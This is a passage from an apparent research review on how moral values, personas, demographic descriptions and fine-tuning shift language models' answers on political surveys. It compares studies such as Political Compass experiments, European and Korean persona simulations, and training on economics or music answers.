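| Purity | 7.50 | 5.52 | 5.99 | 7.39 |
| Utilitarianism | 3.31 | 3.67 | 5.37 | 6.08 |
| Deontology | 4.01 | 3.07 | 2.60 | 4.56 |

Switching the prompt from the first person to the third increased the shift for six of the seven values, although fairness barely changed. The campaign prompt increased all seven shifts further. For example, authority's mean shift on the social axis was 6.80 in the first person, 7.53 in the third, and 9.28 with the campaign prompt.

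The simplest interpretation is that the models know which political positions go with which moral outlooks in people. They can use this knowledge to predict a stranger's answers, choose a slogan for a voter or play the person described in the prompt, none of which requires the model to hold the value. When a model answers in the first person, the assistant's usual positions may also slightly limit how far its answers shift. Yuan and colleagues suggest something similar, because for five of the seven values, models' first-person reasons were less firmly based on the assigned value than their third-person reasons.

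A simple model gives an idea of how strong that restraint might be. Suppose that a share $w$ of a first-person answer comes from the assistant's default position, and the rest from an inference about someone with the stated values. The default is the same whether the model endorses or rejects the value, so it cancels out of the shift:

$$\Delta_{\text{first}} = (1-w)\,\Delta_{\text{third}}$$

The shifts for the seven values average 6.08 points in the first person and 6.72 in the third, so $w$ would be about 10%. For Schwartz's ten values, the averages are 5.78 and 5.80, which makes $w$ practically zero. Five of those ten shifts were longer in the third person and five were shorter. The restraint is therefore weak at best, and the claim that third-person prompts amplify the effect holds for these seven values but not in general. The campaign effect is much more consistent, since all 17 shifts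 were longer in the campaign setting than in the third person.

The prompts also differ in ways other than whose values they describe. The third-person and campaign prompts tell the model to disregard its own opinion, but the first-person prompt does not. The named-value prompt addresses the model as "you", like the first-person prompt, yet it produced longer shifts than the third-person prompt for every value except utilitarianism. A plain statement that the model strongly endorses authority may be a clearer instruction to play a part than six completed questions.

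Another explanation for the campaign results is that a strategist has a reason to exaggerate. Models chose "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" more often in the campaign setting, and the team warns that this setting may overstate the link between morals and politics. Exaggeration could also affect the third-person predictions. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) investigates whether models share a human habit of starting from a kernel of truth about a political party and overstating how typical it is.

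Abdulhai and colleagues found signs of such a caricature in GPT-3. Telling the model that it was politically conservative moved its moral scores further from those of real conservatives, mainly because it then gave too little weight to fairness.

The same team also showed that a political label and the values that usually go with it can have different effects. They asked GPT-3 to donate to the charity Save the Children. It gave an average of $93 with no added prompt, $24 when told it was conservative, and $145 when told that it would sacrifice itself for its country. The last prompt had raised its loyalty score the most. Loyalty usually goes with conservatism, so if the label had worked through loyalty, it should have raised donations too. GPT-3 is obsolete and the team ran each prompt only 20 times, but the gap is hard to explain if labels and values are interchangeable cues.

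Size affects how well a model plays these roles, but larger models are not always better at it. Among four Qwen 2.5 models, the smallest, with 7 billion parameters, changed its stance least often, and its campaign answers were closest to its first-person ones. The 32-billion-parameter model changed its stance more than the 72-billion-parameter one.

### Applying a value or recalling who holds it

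The value explanation can be true of the characters a model plays even if the model has no values of its own. But the Political Compass's topics are among the most discussed in politics, so the test can't show whether a model is applying the stated value or repeating the usual opinions of people who hold it.

When told to hold a moral value, the models may be recalling the politics that writers associate with it rather than working out what it implies. Naming authority moved the models in almost exactly the same direction, with an agreement of 0.96, compared with 0.22 for utilitarianism. Utilitarianism offers a more definite rule for judging policies than authority does, but writers associate it much less with one side of politics. The evidence is only suggestive, because applying utilitarianism also requires facts about a policy's consequences, and models that assume different facts could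 reasonably reach different conclusions.

The team cautions that models simulate ideological responses from statistical correlations in their training data, and that the coordinates are not beliefs. They call conclusions from output patterns "indicative rather than definitive" and recommend looking inside the models, as *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* does for two of the 12.

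Yuan and colleagues also describe the experiment more modestly than they did at first. In the January 2026 abstract, they said they were investigating "the causal relationship between moral values and political positioning". In the abstract of the version for the EMNLP conference in October, they say only that they manipulate moral conditioning and observe changes in political behaviour. The later wording is more accurate because the experiment shows that the prompts caused the shifts, but not that they did so through a value represented in the model.

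### Which side of the comparison moves

A shift is the difference between a model's position when told to endorse a value and its position when told to reject it, so it does not show which instruction changed the answers. The paper plots the models' positions without an assigned value, most of them in the libertarian left, but does not list them. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* supports this starting point. It tested seven open models with 11 paraphrases of each statement and found that the larger ones leaned further towards the libertarian left.

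Models that endorsed care averaged (−4.80, −4.00) in the first person, and models that rejected it averaged (0.96, −0.34). The order was reversed for authority, where models that rejected it averaged (−4.06, −4.50) and models that endorsed it averaged (−1.16, 2.31).

Suppose the models' average starting point was (−4, −4), a made-up figure consistent with the plot. Endorsing care would then have moved them only 0.80 points left, while rejecting it would have moved them 4.96 points right, about 86% of the total economic shift. For authority, the endorsing prompt would account for 6.31 of the 6.81 points on the social axis. If the real starting point was near this, telling an assistant to value care or reject authority changes little, because it already answers that way.

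The prompt for rejecting care describes someone who considers cruelty irrelevant to right and wrong and disagrees that hurting a defenceless animal is among the worst things a person can do. Few conservatives resemble this person. In Graham and colleagues' studies, conservatives also rated care highly, though less highly than liberals did. The care shift therefore mostly reflects the difference between the default assistant and a callous character, not the difference between liberals and conservatives.

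The callous character's average position near the centre is also misleading, because its position varied widely between models. Individual models were typically about 4.5 points from that average.

### Overlap between the questionnaires

Some of the moral questions are nearly political questions. A model that has agreed that men and women have different roles in society has partly answered the Political Compass statement that a mother's first duty is to be a homemaker. The purity questions include one on chastity, and the Compass includes one on sex outside marriage. One fairness question is about whether it is wrong that rich children inherit a lot of money while poor children inherit nothing. In these cases, a consistent model would change its political answers without using any general value.

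The overlap is probably too small to explain the whole effect. Five Compass statements closely resemble the authority questions: those on discipline for children, obedience to superiors, mothers as homemakers, questioning authority and making peace with the establishment. If reversing a social statement from one extreme to the other moves the score by about 0.47 points, reversing all five would account for about 2.35 of the 6.80 points, or roughly a third. The named-value prompt is even stronger evidence that overlap isn't the whole explanation, since it contains no moral questions and still moved models by 9.12 points on the social axis.

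The endorsing prompts also show the model a run of agreeing answers, and the rejecting prompts show it a run of disagreeing ones. A model that just continued the run would look more authoritarian whichever value it was told to endorse, because agreement is the authoritarian answer to most of the social statements. This effect can't explain why endorsing care and fairness made models look less authoritarian, but it could inflate the social shifts for loyalty, authority and purity and shrink those for care and fairness.

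### The comparison with people

The team also recruited 100 native English speakers from Britain and the United States, who answered the dilemmas and the Political Compass. It classified participants as endorsing utilitarianism if they judged the utilitarian action appropriate in most of the dilemmas, and applied the same rule to deontology. It then compared 30 people from each group.

| | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
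|---|---|---|
| People, endorsing minus rejecting | (0.77, 1.86) | (−1.34, −1.52) |
| Models, first person | (2.35, 1.95) | (−1.49, −0.68) |
| Models, third person | (2.81, 2.82) | (−1.08, −1.46) |

The directions match in every case. The third-person results are the most relevant because they are predictions about people. They are very close to the human results for deontology, despite the models' poor grasp of that value. For utilitarianism, they predict an economic difference more than three times as large as the one between the human groups. Some overstatement is expected, because the models were shown people who gave the same answer to all six dilemmas, while the human groups included anyone who gave that answer to most of them.

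The human figures are uncertain because each group had only 30 people. Assuming individual scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two groups would have a standard error of about 0.8, so the economic difference of 0.77 for utilitarianism could easily be chance. The average scores of all four groups also fell in the libertarian left, so the participants were not a cross-section of either country.

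Yuan and colleagues take the match as evidence of a "stable mapping from moral profiles to political positions". The comparison doesn't support a claim this strong, because it leaves out all five moral foundations, which produced the longest shifts and are the ones psychologists connect with left and right.

### From a persona back to moral scores

Political identity can also affect the morals a model expresses. In *Moral Mimicry*, Simmons gave older models a liberal or conservative identity, and they wrote text with the moral emphasis typical of that group. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) ran a broader test in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*. They told 15 models to play 100 different personas and had each persona answer the 30 moral foundations questions ten times.

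They call the effect of the personas moral susceptibility. If $\mu_{pq}$ is the average rating that persona $p$ gives to question $q$, then

$$S = \frac{1}{30}\sum_{q=1}^{30} \mathrm{SD}_p\!\left(\mu_{pq}\right)$$

where $\mathrm{SD}_p$ is the standard deviation across personas. $S$ ranged from 0.66 for GPT-4o mini to 1.04 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, on a rating scale from 0 to 5. When a model answered the same question repeatedly as the same persona, its ratings varied much less, with an average standard deviation of about 0.31 for DeepSeek V3 and 0.01 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The personas therefore had a real effect.

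Three of the personas with the largest effects show what the models inferred. The figures are averages over the models.

| Persona | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 4.41 | 2.53 | 2.55 | 1.95 |
| Traditionalist who wants Christmas celebrated only in December | 4.20 | 3.61 | 3.96 | 4.58 | 4.40 |
| Hardcore fan of the football club Galatasaray | 4.12 | 4.66 | 4.74 | 3.18 | 3.03 |
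| Statistician wary of misread results | 2.91 | 3.51 | 1.63 | 1.64 | 1.02 |

The Christmas traditionalist's description doesn't mention obedience or chastity, yet the authority score rose by 2 points and the purity score by almost 2.5. The word "traditionalist" was probably enough for the models to fill in the rest of a familiar type, as the character explanation predicts. But they didn't apply a single conservative template to everyone, since the football fan gained most on loyalty and the traditionalist was as caring as the default assistant. In this experiment, the models inferred the speaker's values, so values cannot always be the starting point of a model's answers.

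Personas changed scores for loyalty, authority and purity more than those for care and fairness. One reason may be that the default assistant already rates care and fairness above 4 out of 5, which leaves little room for those scores to rise. Endorsing care may have had little effect on the models' politics for a similar reason.

Costa and colleagues argue that susceptibility comes mainly from the first stage of training, on text, because it varied little between models and did not clearly depend on which company made them. This evidence is weak, because company still accounted for 54% of the variation in susceptibility, and a test with 15 models from six companies could easily miss a real difference.

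Combining the two experiments gives a rough estimate of how much a persona might change a model's politics by changing its values. Reversing every authority answer moved the models by 6.80 points on the social axis. A typical persona changed ratings of authority questions by about 0.86 points out of 5, or 17% of the scale. If the political effect is proportional, a persona would move a model by a little over 1 point on the 20-point social axis. The estimate ignores the other four foundations, and the two experiments have only GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in common.

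Costa and colleagues didn't ask any political questions, and most of their personas describe a job, a hobby or an opinion rather than an age, sex or race. Yuan and colleagues call demographic descriptions proxies, but none of their five settings includes one. Their results show that stated values can move a model's political answers a long way, but they don't show that values move those answers further than demographic traits would.

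## Demographic, partisan and value descriptions compared

To compare values with demographic traits, an experimenter has to describe both to the same model and measure how much each changes its answers. The comparison also needs real people's answers to the same questions, because a trait could change a model's answers a lot but make little difference to people's. Several experiments from 2026 make parts of this comparison. Some describe the user, some describe a character for the model to play, and others describe real people whose answers the model has to reproduce, so a result from one kind of experiment may not hold for another.

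### A user's ideology against a user's traits

In *Framing the Narrative*, a team led from University College London put a short biography of the user before questions from American, British and Australian election surveys. One describes a liberal Black man in his 40s who finished secondary school. The team combined three ideologies (liberal, conservative and neutral) with ten races, three genders, six ages and five levels of education to make 2,700 biographies. The results concern how the default assistant answers different users, because the model wasn't asked to play the person described.

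The team measured the effect of each attribute with partial eta squared:

$$\eta_p^2=\frac{SS_{\text{attribute}}}{SS_{\text{attribute}}+SS_{\text{residual}}}$$

Here $SS_{\text{attribute}}$ is the variation in answers associated with the attribute, and $SS_{\text{residual}}$ is the variation that remains after accounting for all the attributes, the topic and the country. For the six open models, ideology scored between 0.124 and 0.370, and no other attribute exceeded 0.019. Ideology scored 0.176 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.102 for GPT-6 Luna, and no other attribute exceeded 0.007 for either model.

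These figures make the demographic effects look smaller than they are, because the measure squares differences. A gap a third as large counts for only about a ninth as much. The next table shows, for each trait, the gap between the two categories that were furthest apart, in points on the five-point answer scale.

| | Command A | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
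| Liberal against conservative | 0.83 | 1.47 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Gender | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Race | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Education | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Age | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| All four traits added up | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

For Cohere's Command A, the four traits together could separate two users almost as far as ideology does. But the two users would have to be a very unusual pair, such as a 20-year-old Jewish non-binary person with a postgraduate degree and a 60-year-old Central Asian man with no formal education. The gap between a man and a woman was only 0.08. For Claude Haiku 5.5, even the most extreme pair would differ only about a quarter as much as a liberal and a conservative.

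Race and age might matter more if the biographies left out ideology. Two thirds of them named the user's political side, which left little for the model to infer about the user's politics from other details. The demographic figures are therefore closer to the difference a trait makes once the prompt has stated the user's politics than to the trait's total effect.

The large effect of ideology is weak evidence about where positions come from, because the word "conservative", like a party label, already contains part of the answer to a question about gun control. An assistant that changes its answer after reading the word is accommodating the user, as Törnberg and Schimmel also found when they changed who seemed to be asking. The assistant can do this without working out what the user values.

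### Group differences that point the wrong way

Small demographic effects in a model would be a good result if they matched those in people. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 640 Korean personas, balanced by sex, age, education and region. GPT-6 Sol played each persona and chose between two positions on eight policy questions, four about the environment and four about the low birth rate. The team compared groups of personas with the same groups in two national surveys of about 3,000 people each.

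When one group of Koreans favoured a position more than another group did, the personas differed in the same direction in 49 of 110 comparisons. They differed in the opposite direction in 51 and showed no difference in ten, so they did no better than chance. Many of the human differences were small enough to be sampling error, but the personas did no better on the 39 differences larger than 5 percentage points, matching 14 and reversing 19. None of the six models tested matched more than 51 of the 110.

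On one question, respondents chose between stronger environmental penalties and voluntary efforts by citizens and firms. Among personas aged 60 and over, 32% chose penalties, the lowest share of any group. Among real Koreans of that age, 53% chose penalties, slightly more than the 49% of those under 30.

This failure is evidence against the accuracy of the personas, but not necessarily against the demographic explanation. The model did connect age with an opinion about penalties, but wrongly. A model could take all its positions from group stereotypes and still fail this test if the stereotypes came from American text or from jokes about old people.

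### Three ways to move an answer

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* seems to contradict these results. In that study, seven models took the Political Compass Test while playing a wide range of invented people, and their positions spread across the chart. The larger models' positions spread further, and these models also responded more strongly when the description named an ideology. Right-authoritarian labels moved the models further than left-libertarian ones did.

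Jang and colleagues removed the persona descriptions step by step and found that personas changed answers in Korea too. The table shows the percentage who chose the first of the two positions on four of the eight questions. It also shows the average gap from the survey across all eight.

| | No persona | "Korean citizen" | Four traits | Full biography | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate strategy | 1 | 19 | 89 | 97 | 70 |
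| Climate technology | 100 | 100 | 76 | 12 | 51 |
| Housing | 49 | 50 | 97 | 98 | 53 |
| Environmental means | 18 | 16 | 38 | 43 | 54 |
| Average gap in points | 41 | 39 | 30 | 31 | |

Adding sex, age, education and region raised support for one climate strategy from 19% to 89%. But it moved nearly all the personas to the same side, whatever their age or region. The model may have switched from answering as an institution to answering as a private citizen, which would fit the character explanation better than the demographic one.

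A description can move a model's answers away from its default, separate one group's answers from another's, and make those differences match the ones between real groups. The Korean personas shifted answers on a large scale but did not reproduce the differences between real groups. The Political Compass study is evidence that descriptions can shift answers and separate groups, but it had no human answers for comparison. Its personas also differed in their interests and outlooks, which are more informative about politics than a birth year. The biographies in *Framing the Narrative* separated users by ideology and hardly by anything else. These results are compatible, and together they give little support to the idea that age, sex or region alone determines a model's positions.

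### Values against demographics in predicting surveys

Descriptions of values do better when the task is to predict a population's answers. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) used World Values Survey respondents from ten countries, including Ghana, Japan, Jordan and Sweden. They turned each respondent's answers to a few questions about religion, authority and social norms into short sentences. Using these sentences, a model answered other survey questions as that person, and the researchers averaged its answers across many respondents to predict the country's average.

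The error is the distance between the predicted and the real average, divided by the length of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 10, a prediction of 6.0 where the real average is 5.1 has an error of 0.9/9, or 0.1. Personas built from values had consistently lower errors than personas built from traits such as age, gender and education. The improvement was largest for countries that appear rarely in the models' training text, such as Ghana.

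Adding the person's nationality greatly changed the error of the demographic personas but had only a modest effect on the error of the value personas. The value sentences apparently already contained much of the information that nationality provides. The model's predictions were substantially worse when the researchers gave it the same survey answers as worked examples instead of sentences.

The comparison gives values an advantage because the value sentences and the test questions come from the same survey and both cover religion and ethics. Someone's view of religious authority will naturally predict their other religious views better than their age does. These value descriptions were more useful for prediction, but the model may have used them as hints about related questions rather than as general standards.

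*ExpertIVS* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such hints matter by simulating 480 people from 12 countries who had answered the World Values Survey. A model summarised each person's answers under 13 topics, such as migration, religion and economics, and separately summarised their demographic traits. A model with these summaries in its prompt then filled in the questionnaire as that person. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it leaned the same way as the person's real answer.

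The model's accuracy was 90.78% with all the summaries and 90.54% without the demographic one. This small difference isn't surprising, because the value summaries already contained the answers in condensed form. In a harder test, the researchers removed the summary of one topic and asked about that topic, so the model had to generalise from the other twelve. Its accuracy was then 57.4% with the demographic summary and 54.8% without it.

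Demographics therefore help when direct evidence is missing, though only by 2.6 points. Removing the summary of the topic itself lowered the score by over 33 points. If a few general values determined people's opinions, and the model could apply them, the other twelve summaries should have made up for more of that loss. But people's views on migration may not follow closely from their views on religion, in which case no method could do much better.

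Wang and colleagues never removed all the value summaries while keeping the demographic one, so they didn't measure how much values contribute overall. They also asked the model to infer people's traits from their values, and the two clearly don't carry the same information. The model often identified the country, but it got age right for only 10% of the Kenyans and education right for only 7.5% of the Indians.

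### Fourteen thousand matched respondents

The most direct comparison puts values and traits in the same description and measures their effects on the model and on the person it describes. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 personas from real respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona listed 31 facts:

- the person's country
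- nine social facts, such as age, gender, education, household income and health
- the person's answers to 21 of Schwartz's value questions, such as how much they care about equal treatment or following rules

Two models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, answered 15 survey questions as each persona. The questions covered trust, politics, immigration, income differences, authority, climate, religion and life satisfaction. Each question came in a separate conversation, so the model could not make its answers consistent with earlier ones.

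Suchecki and Florès then fitted the same regression to the people's answers and to each model's, to see how well the 31 facts predicted them. For every question they calculated

$$\text{explained variation}=R^2\times\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{model's answers})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{people's answers})}$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the model's own variation that the facts predict in cases left out of the fitting. Multiplying by the ratio of the variances puts people and models on one scale, on which 1 is the whole variation in people's answers. The persona explained 0.192 of that variation for people, 0.617 for Gemini and 0.468 for GPT-5-mini. The researchers call this over-determination.

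Part of the contrast follows from the design, because a model has little besides the 31 facts to base its answer on, while a person's answer also depends on the rest of their life. An ideal predictor would give each persona the average answer of people who match the description, so the facts would explain all of the variation in its answers. But that variation would be only about 0.192, so Gemini's personas differed from one another far more than they should have. The figures for each question imply that about half of Gemini's persona-driven variation, and about two fifths of GPT-5-mini's, followed the pattern found in people. The rest came from differences between personas that aren't found between real people with those descriptions.

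Errors in human answers can't explain much of the gap in predictability between people and GPT-5-mini. Survey answers are partly noise, which makes people look less predictable, but noise would have to make up more than three quarters of the variation in a typical answer to close the gap. Asking the model the same question repeatedly doesn't restore the missing variety either, because its answers varied only 12% as much as real people's answers vary around what the 31 facts predict.

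The exaggeration was especially large on whether children should learn obedience. The persona explained about 1.22 for both models and 0.23 for people, so the differences between personas were larger than all the differences between real respondents. Interest in politics showed the opposite pattern. GPT-5-mini made 89% of its personas "quite interested", compared with 33% of people, which left little variation to explain.

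The personas also poorly matched the individuals they were based on. Predictions from the regression on the 31 facts correlated at 0.44 with people's real answers. Gemini's answers correlated at 0.28 and GPT-5-mini's at 0.26, although both models had the same facts and far more general knowledge.

The European personas broadly followed the differences between people. Their answers had average correlations with the regression's predictions of 0.59 for Gemini and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini. The contrast with the Korean study may come from the studies' designs. The European descriptions included 21 values, and the study compared people across 28 countries. The Korean test compared demographic groups within one country, where the differences between people are smaller and harder to predict.

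### Fewer independent opinions

If a few values govern many positions, answers to different questions should move together. Suchecki and Florès measured this with the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent patterns a set of answers contains. If $\lambda_k$ is the amount of variation along the $k$-th pattern, then

$$PR=\frac{\left(\sum_k\lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k\lambda_k^2}$$

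The ratio would be 15 if answers to the 15 questions were unrelated, and 1 if they all rose and fell together. It was 9.67 for people, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini. The personas therefore had about half as many independent opinions as the people they represented, which made them more like Converse's congressional candidates than his voters.

The value explanation predicts such a result, but so does the character explanation, because a model that plays familiar types will give each type its standard opinions. To tell the two explanations apart, we need to know which facts in the description affected the answers.

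### Sharing out the credit

Facts about a person are correlated. Religious people are older on average, for example, so a regression doesn't directly show how much of the prediction comes from age and how much from traditional values. Suchecki and Florès used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors. The method adds the facts to the regression in different orders, measures how much each one improves the fit when added, and averages each fact's improvements across the orders.

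Suppose, in an invented case, that demographics alone give a fit of 0.10, values alone give 0.14, and both together give 0.19. If demographics enter first, they add 0.10 and values add the remaining 0.09. If values enter first, they add 0.14 and demographics add only 0.05. The Shapley shares are the averages over the two orders:

$$\phi_{\text{demographics}}=\frac{0.10+0.05}{2}=0.075,\qquad \phi_{\text{values}}=\frac{0.09+0.14}{2}=0.115$$

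The shares add up to the full 0.19. The two sets of facts overlap by 0.05 (0.10 + 0.14 − 0.19), and the method splits this overlap equally between them. The split would be equal even if people's upbringing had caused their values, though one could then argue that the whole overlap should go to demographics. Shapley shares divide predictive credit fairly, but they don't measure how much of a trait's effect passes through values.

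The table divides the explained variation in this way. Small differences from the totals above are due to rounding.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.060 | 0.087 | 0.037 |
| Nine social facts | 0.059 | 0.221 | 0.081 |
| 21 values | 0.072 | 0.310 | 0.351 |
| Values' average share per question | 37.1% | 52.9% | 69.9% |

Country, social facts and values each accounted for about a third of the predictable part of real people's political ideology, while values accounted for most of it in the models. Values also separated the personas more than four times as much as they separated real people.

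The percentages do not show, however, how much Gemini exaggerated the social facts. These explained 0.221 in Gemini, nearly four times the 0.059 in people, so Gemini exaggerated the importance of age, education and income almost as much as that of values. GPT-5-mini exaggerated the social facts by only about a third, and it gave country less weight than it has in people. It is reasonable to conclude that values matter more than demographics in both models, though demographics are not negligible in either.

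The prompt layout may have given the values an advantage, because the 21 values always came last, immediately before the question. Suchecki and Florès didn't test any other order. All the prompts also told the model to answer as "a consumer", an odd role for a question about loyalty to political leaders.

### Picking the closest fact

A model could show a large share for values without reasoning from them, by basing its answer on whichever fact in the description is closest to the question. Suchecki and Florès call this semantic anchoring, and their results for single questions fit it well.

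On personal responsibility for climate change, valuing care for nature accounted for 62.4% of the predictable part of GPT-5-mini's answers and 53.5% of Gemini's, compared with 24.9% of people's. On whether the government should reduce income differences, belief in equal treatment accounted for 67.0% for GPT-5-mini and 47.6% for Gemini, compared with 14.1% for people. Country was the best predictor of people's answers to both questions, though it has no obvious connection in meaning with either.

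If the models were matching descriptions to questions, they did so by meaning and not just by shared words. The description "Doing what is told and following rules" shares no important word with a question about obedience and respect for authority, yet it accounted for 67.3% of the predictable part of GPT-5-mini's answers to that question.

Value reasoning could also explain these results, because someone who cares about nature has good reason to feel responsible for the climate. A value should also apply to several issues, and equal treatment provides further support by being the leading fact in GPT-5-mini's answers about both income differences and admitting immigrants of another ethnic group. But equal treatment's share fell from 67.0% on income differences to 18.9% on immigration, which is less closely related to it in meaning.

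When a question had no obviously related value, the models relied on demographic facts just as they relied on values elsewhere. GPT-5-mini's answers on life satisfaction depended mainly on household income (36.4%) and health (30.9%), and both models' answers on confidence in taking part in politics depended most on years of education. The high overall share for values may therefore reflect the choice of questions. Most of the 15 questions asked about attitudes, and the fact in the description most closely related to an attitude was usually a value. With the same models, a survey about jobs, health and housing might have given demographic traits the larger share.

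### Taking the closest facts away

The Shapley shares come from correlations, so the researchers also ran an experiment. For each question, they found the three facts that had mattered most to GPT-5-mini's responses and withheld them from the prompts for 1,000 personas. In one version they deleted the three lines, and in another they kept the lines but replaced the answers with "not recorded".

The explained variation fell from 0.427 to 0.230 with the lines deleted and to 0.219 with the answers replaced. The model had therefore used those facts, and the similar results show that a shorter prompt wasn't the main cause of the drop. More than half of the answers changed, compared with 29.5% when the researchers asked the same question twice.

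The model also relied more on the 28 remaining facts after the deletion. They explained 0.184 of the variation when the model had all 31 facts, and 0.230 afterward. The three deleted facts had added 0.427 − 0.184 = 0.243, so the others made up for about 19% of the loss, or 14% in the "not recorded" version. In an earlier run, the researchers removed only the most important fact, and the second most important took its place on 13 of the 15 questions.

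If the model had inferred a person's general values from the whole description, removing three facts should have reduced the explained variation less, because related answers would still have pointed to the same value. The clearest example is the question about loyalty to leaders. Explained variation fell by about 90% when the description left out the persona's answers on following rules, strong government and tradition. The description still included "behaving properly", which Schwartz treats as an expression of the same value as following rules. The same happened on life satisfaction when income, health and main activity were missing, so the drop wasn't limited to values.

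For immigration, however, removing the facts about equal treatment, understanding different people and country made the description explain 18–26% more variation in answers about admitting immigrants. The new leading fact was an interest in "new and different things in life". That interest is a weak reason to admit people of "a different race or ethnic group", but both phrases contain the word "different". The model may have matched the wording, or it may have associated both with an open-minded type of person who favours novelty and immigration.

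On balance, the masking experiment favours matching over reasoning from general values, at least for GPT-5-mini. It doesn't settle the question, because the remaining facts may have predicted the missing ones poorly in the survey itself. It also tested only that model, which is no longer among the best.

A better test would put a policy's wording in conflict with the persona's value. Suppose the invented housing subsidy for well-off tenants were called the "Equal Homes Act". A model playing a persona that puts equality first should support the act if it matches wording and oppose it if it applies the value. The experimenter could then ask about a proposal that reduces inequality but is described without any words related to equality.

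### From values to left and right

A stated value can also lead a model to infer a political side, which then affects all its other answers. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (Yeste, Greco and colleagues, 2026) shows this with 791 personas played by gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. Each persona had a short biography and a value profile. Some profiles gave moral foundation scores and answers, and others the person's position on the World Values Survey's cultural map. No description contained an ideological label.

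The researchers asked each persona to place itself on a scale from 1, furthest left, to 10, furthest right. Personas with higher scores for care and equality placed themselves further left, and those with higher scores for authority, loyalty and proportionality (the view that rewards should match contributions) placed themselves further right. The rank correlations reached −0.87 for the values associated with the left and 0.67 for those associated with the right. The biographies may also have influenced the placements, but correlations this strong suggest that the values had a large influence.

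The value prompts in Yuan and colleagues' experiment may therefore have worked partly by suggesting a political side.

Yeste and colleagues' main experiment tested whether an inferred side affects a persona's judgements. The personas judged 1,075 posts by the leaders of Spain's three main parties: the Socialist Pedro Sánchez, the conservative Alberto Núñez Feijóo and Santiago Abascal of the radical-right party Vox. The researchers removed the leaders' and parties' names from the text and showed each post four times, once without an author and once under each leader's name. A persona that judged only whether the text agreed with its values would have given the same verdict all four times.

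Naming Sánchez or Feijóo lowered average support by 0.10 on a scale from −1 (reject) to +1 (support), and naming Abascal lowered it by 0.19. Among left-wing personas, support fell least with Sánchez's name and most with Abascal's, while among right-wing personas it fell least with Feijóo's and most with Sánchez's. The prompt for judging posts didn't include the persona's left–right placement, so the model must have inferred each persona's sympathies from its values and biography.

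A leader's name can be legitimate evidence, because a promise to control immigration may mean something different coming from Abascal than from Sánchez. But the leaders' names affected posts on all four topics, and on the three topics other than corruption, the name of the ideologically closest leader usually carried little or no penalty. People do much the same when they judge a policy by the party behind it.

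The personas' preferences also appear to depend on what the model had learned about the leaders. The left-wing, centrist and right-wing groups of personas each ranked the three leaders in the same order as similar Spaniards did on average in 48 national surveys from 2022 to 2026. The match held in every survey up to June 2024, when the model's training data ends, and weakened among right-wing respondents from 2025. The personas' values had stayed the same, but real right-wing voters had changed their view of the leaders, and the training data did not include that change.

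## How training on one subject changes political answers on others

When a persona prompt describes someone's values, the model can answer a political question by finding the closest fact in the description. Fine-tuning removes that shortcut because the prompt can contain only the question. If training a model on answers about taxes also changes its answers about prisons, the training must have changed something the model uses for both subjects.

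The link between the two subjects could be a value, such as distrust of government, or a character, if the model now answers as someone with conservative views on both. It could also be a loose association between words, which *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024) calls semantic leakage. When told that a man likes yellow, GPT-4o completed a sentence about his job with "school bus driver". Similarly, words about tax cuts might make other conservative phrases more likely, even if no value or character connects them.

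Almost any training may change a model's political answers. Kamal and colleagues trained four small open models on political and neutral texts for four kinds of task. The neutral texts significantly changed the Political Compass social score in 15 of 16 cases, and the political texts did so in 13. Each kind of text significantly changed the economic score in 11 of 16 cases. A change in political answers is therefore weak evidence that the content of the training caused it, unless the direction of the change matches that content.

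### Economics, music and workplace advice

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, found that training a model on one political topic shifted its answers on others in the same direction. They trained GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B on left-leaning or right-leaning answers about a single topic, after removing questions that touched on the other topics. Training on right-leaning answers about race made GPT-3.5 lean strongly right on science. A hundred examples were enough to shift a model across topics. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) links this spread to neurons that affect political answers on many topics.

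The answers in that experiment were partisan by design. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tried milder material. (Robert Graham is not the psychologist who studied moral foundations.) They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on small sets of questions and answers, each limited to one subject:

- Economics: 200 questions with right-leaning, left-leaning or balanced answers in dry academic prose. Asked about the best tax base, the right-leaning version warns against taxing capital and the left-leaning version recommends taxing wealth.
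- Business: 62 practical questions about matters such as pricing and investment, answered with a slight slant either way.
- Country or hip-hop: 100 questions about musical taste, answered either by a country fan or by someone who prefers hip-hop, pop and indie.
- Classical or popular: 150 questions about what makes music good, answered either by a classical-music snob or by someone open to everything.
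- Workplace policy: 50 questions from managers, with answers that look for systemic causes and take the affected employee's side.

The team measured the breadth of the effect by asking about ten other topics, including criminal justice, health and cultural taste. An unmodified GPT-4.1 scored every answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left). For each question $p$, the shift is the trained model's average score minus the original model's:

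$$\Delta(p)=\bar{s}_{\text{trained}}(p)-\bar{s}_{\text{original}}(p)$$

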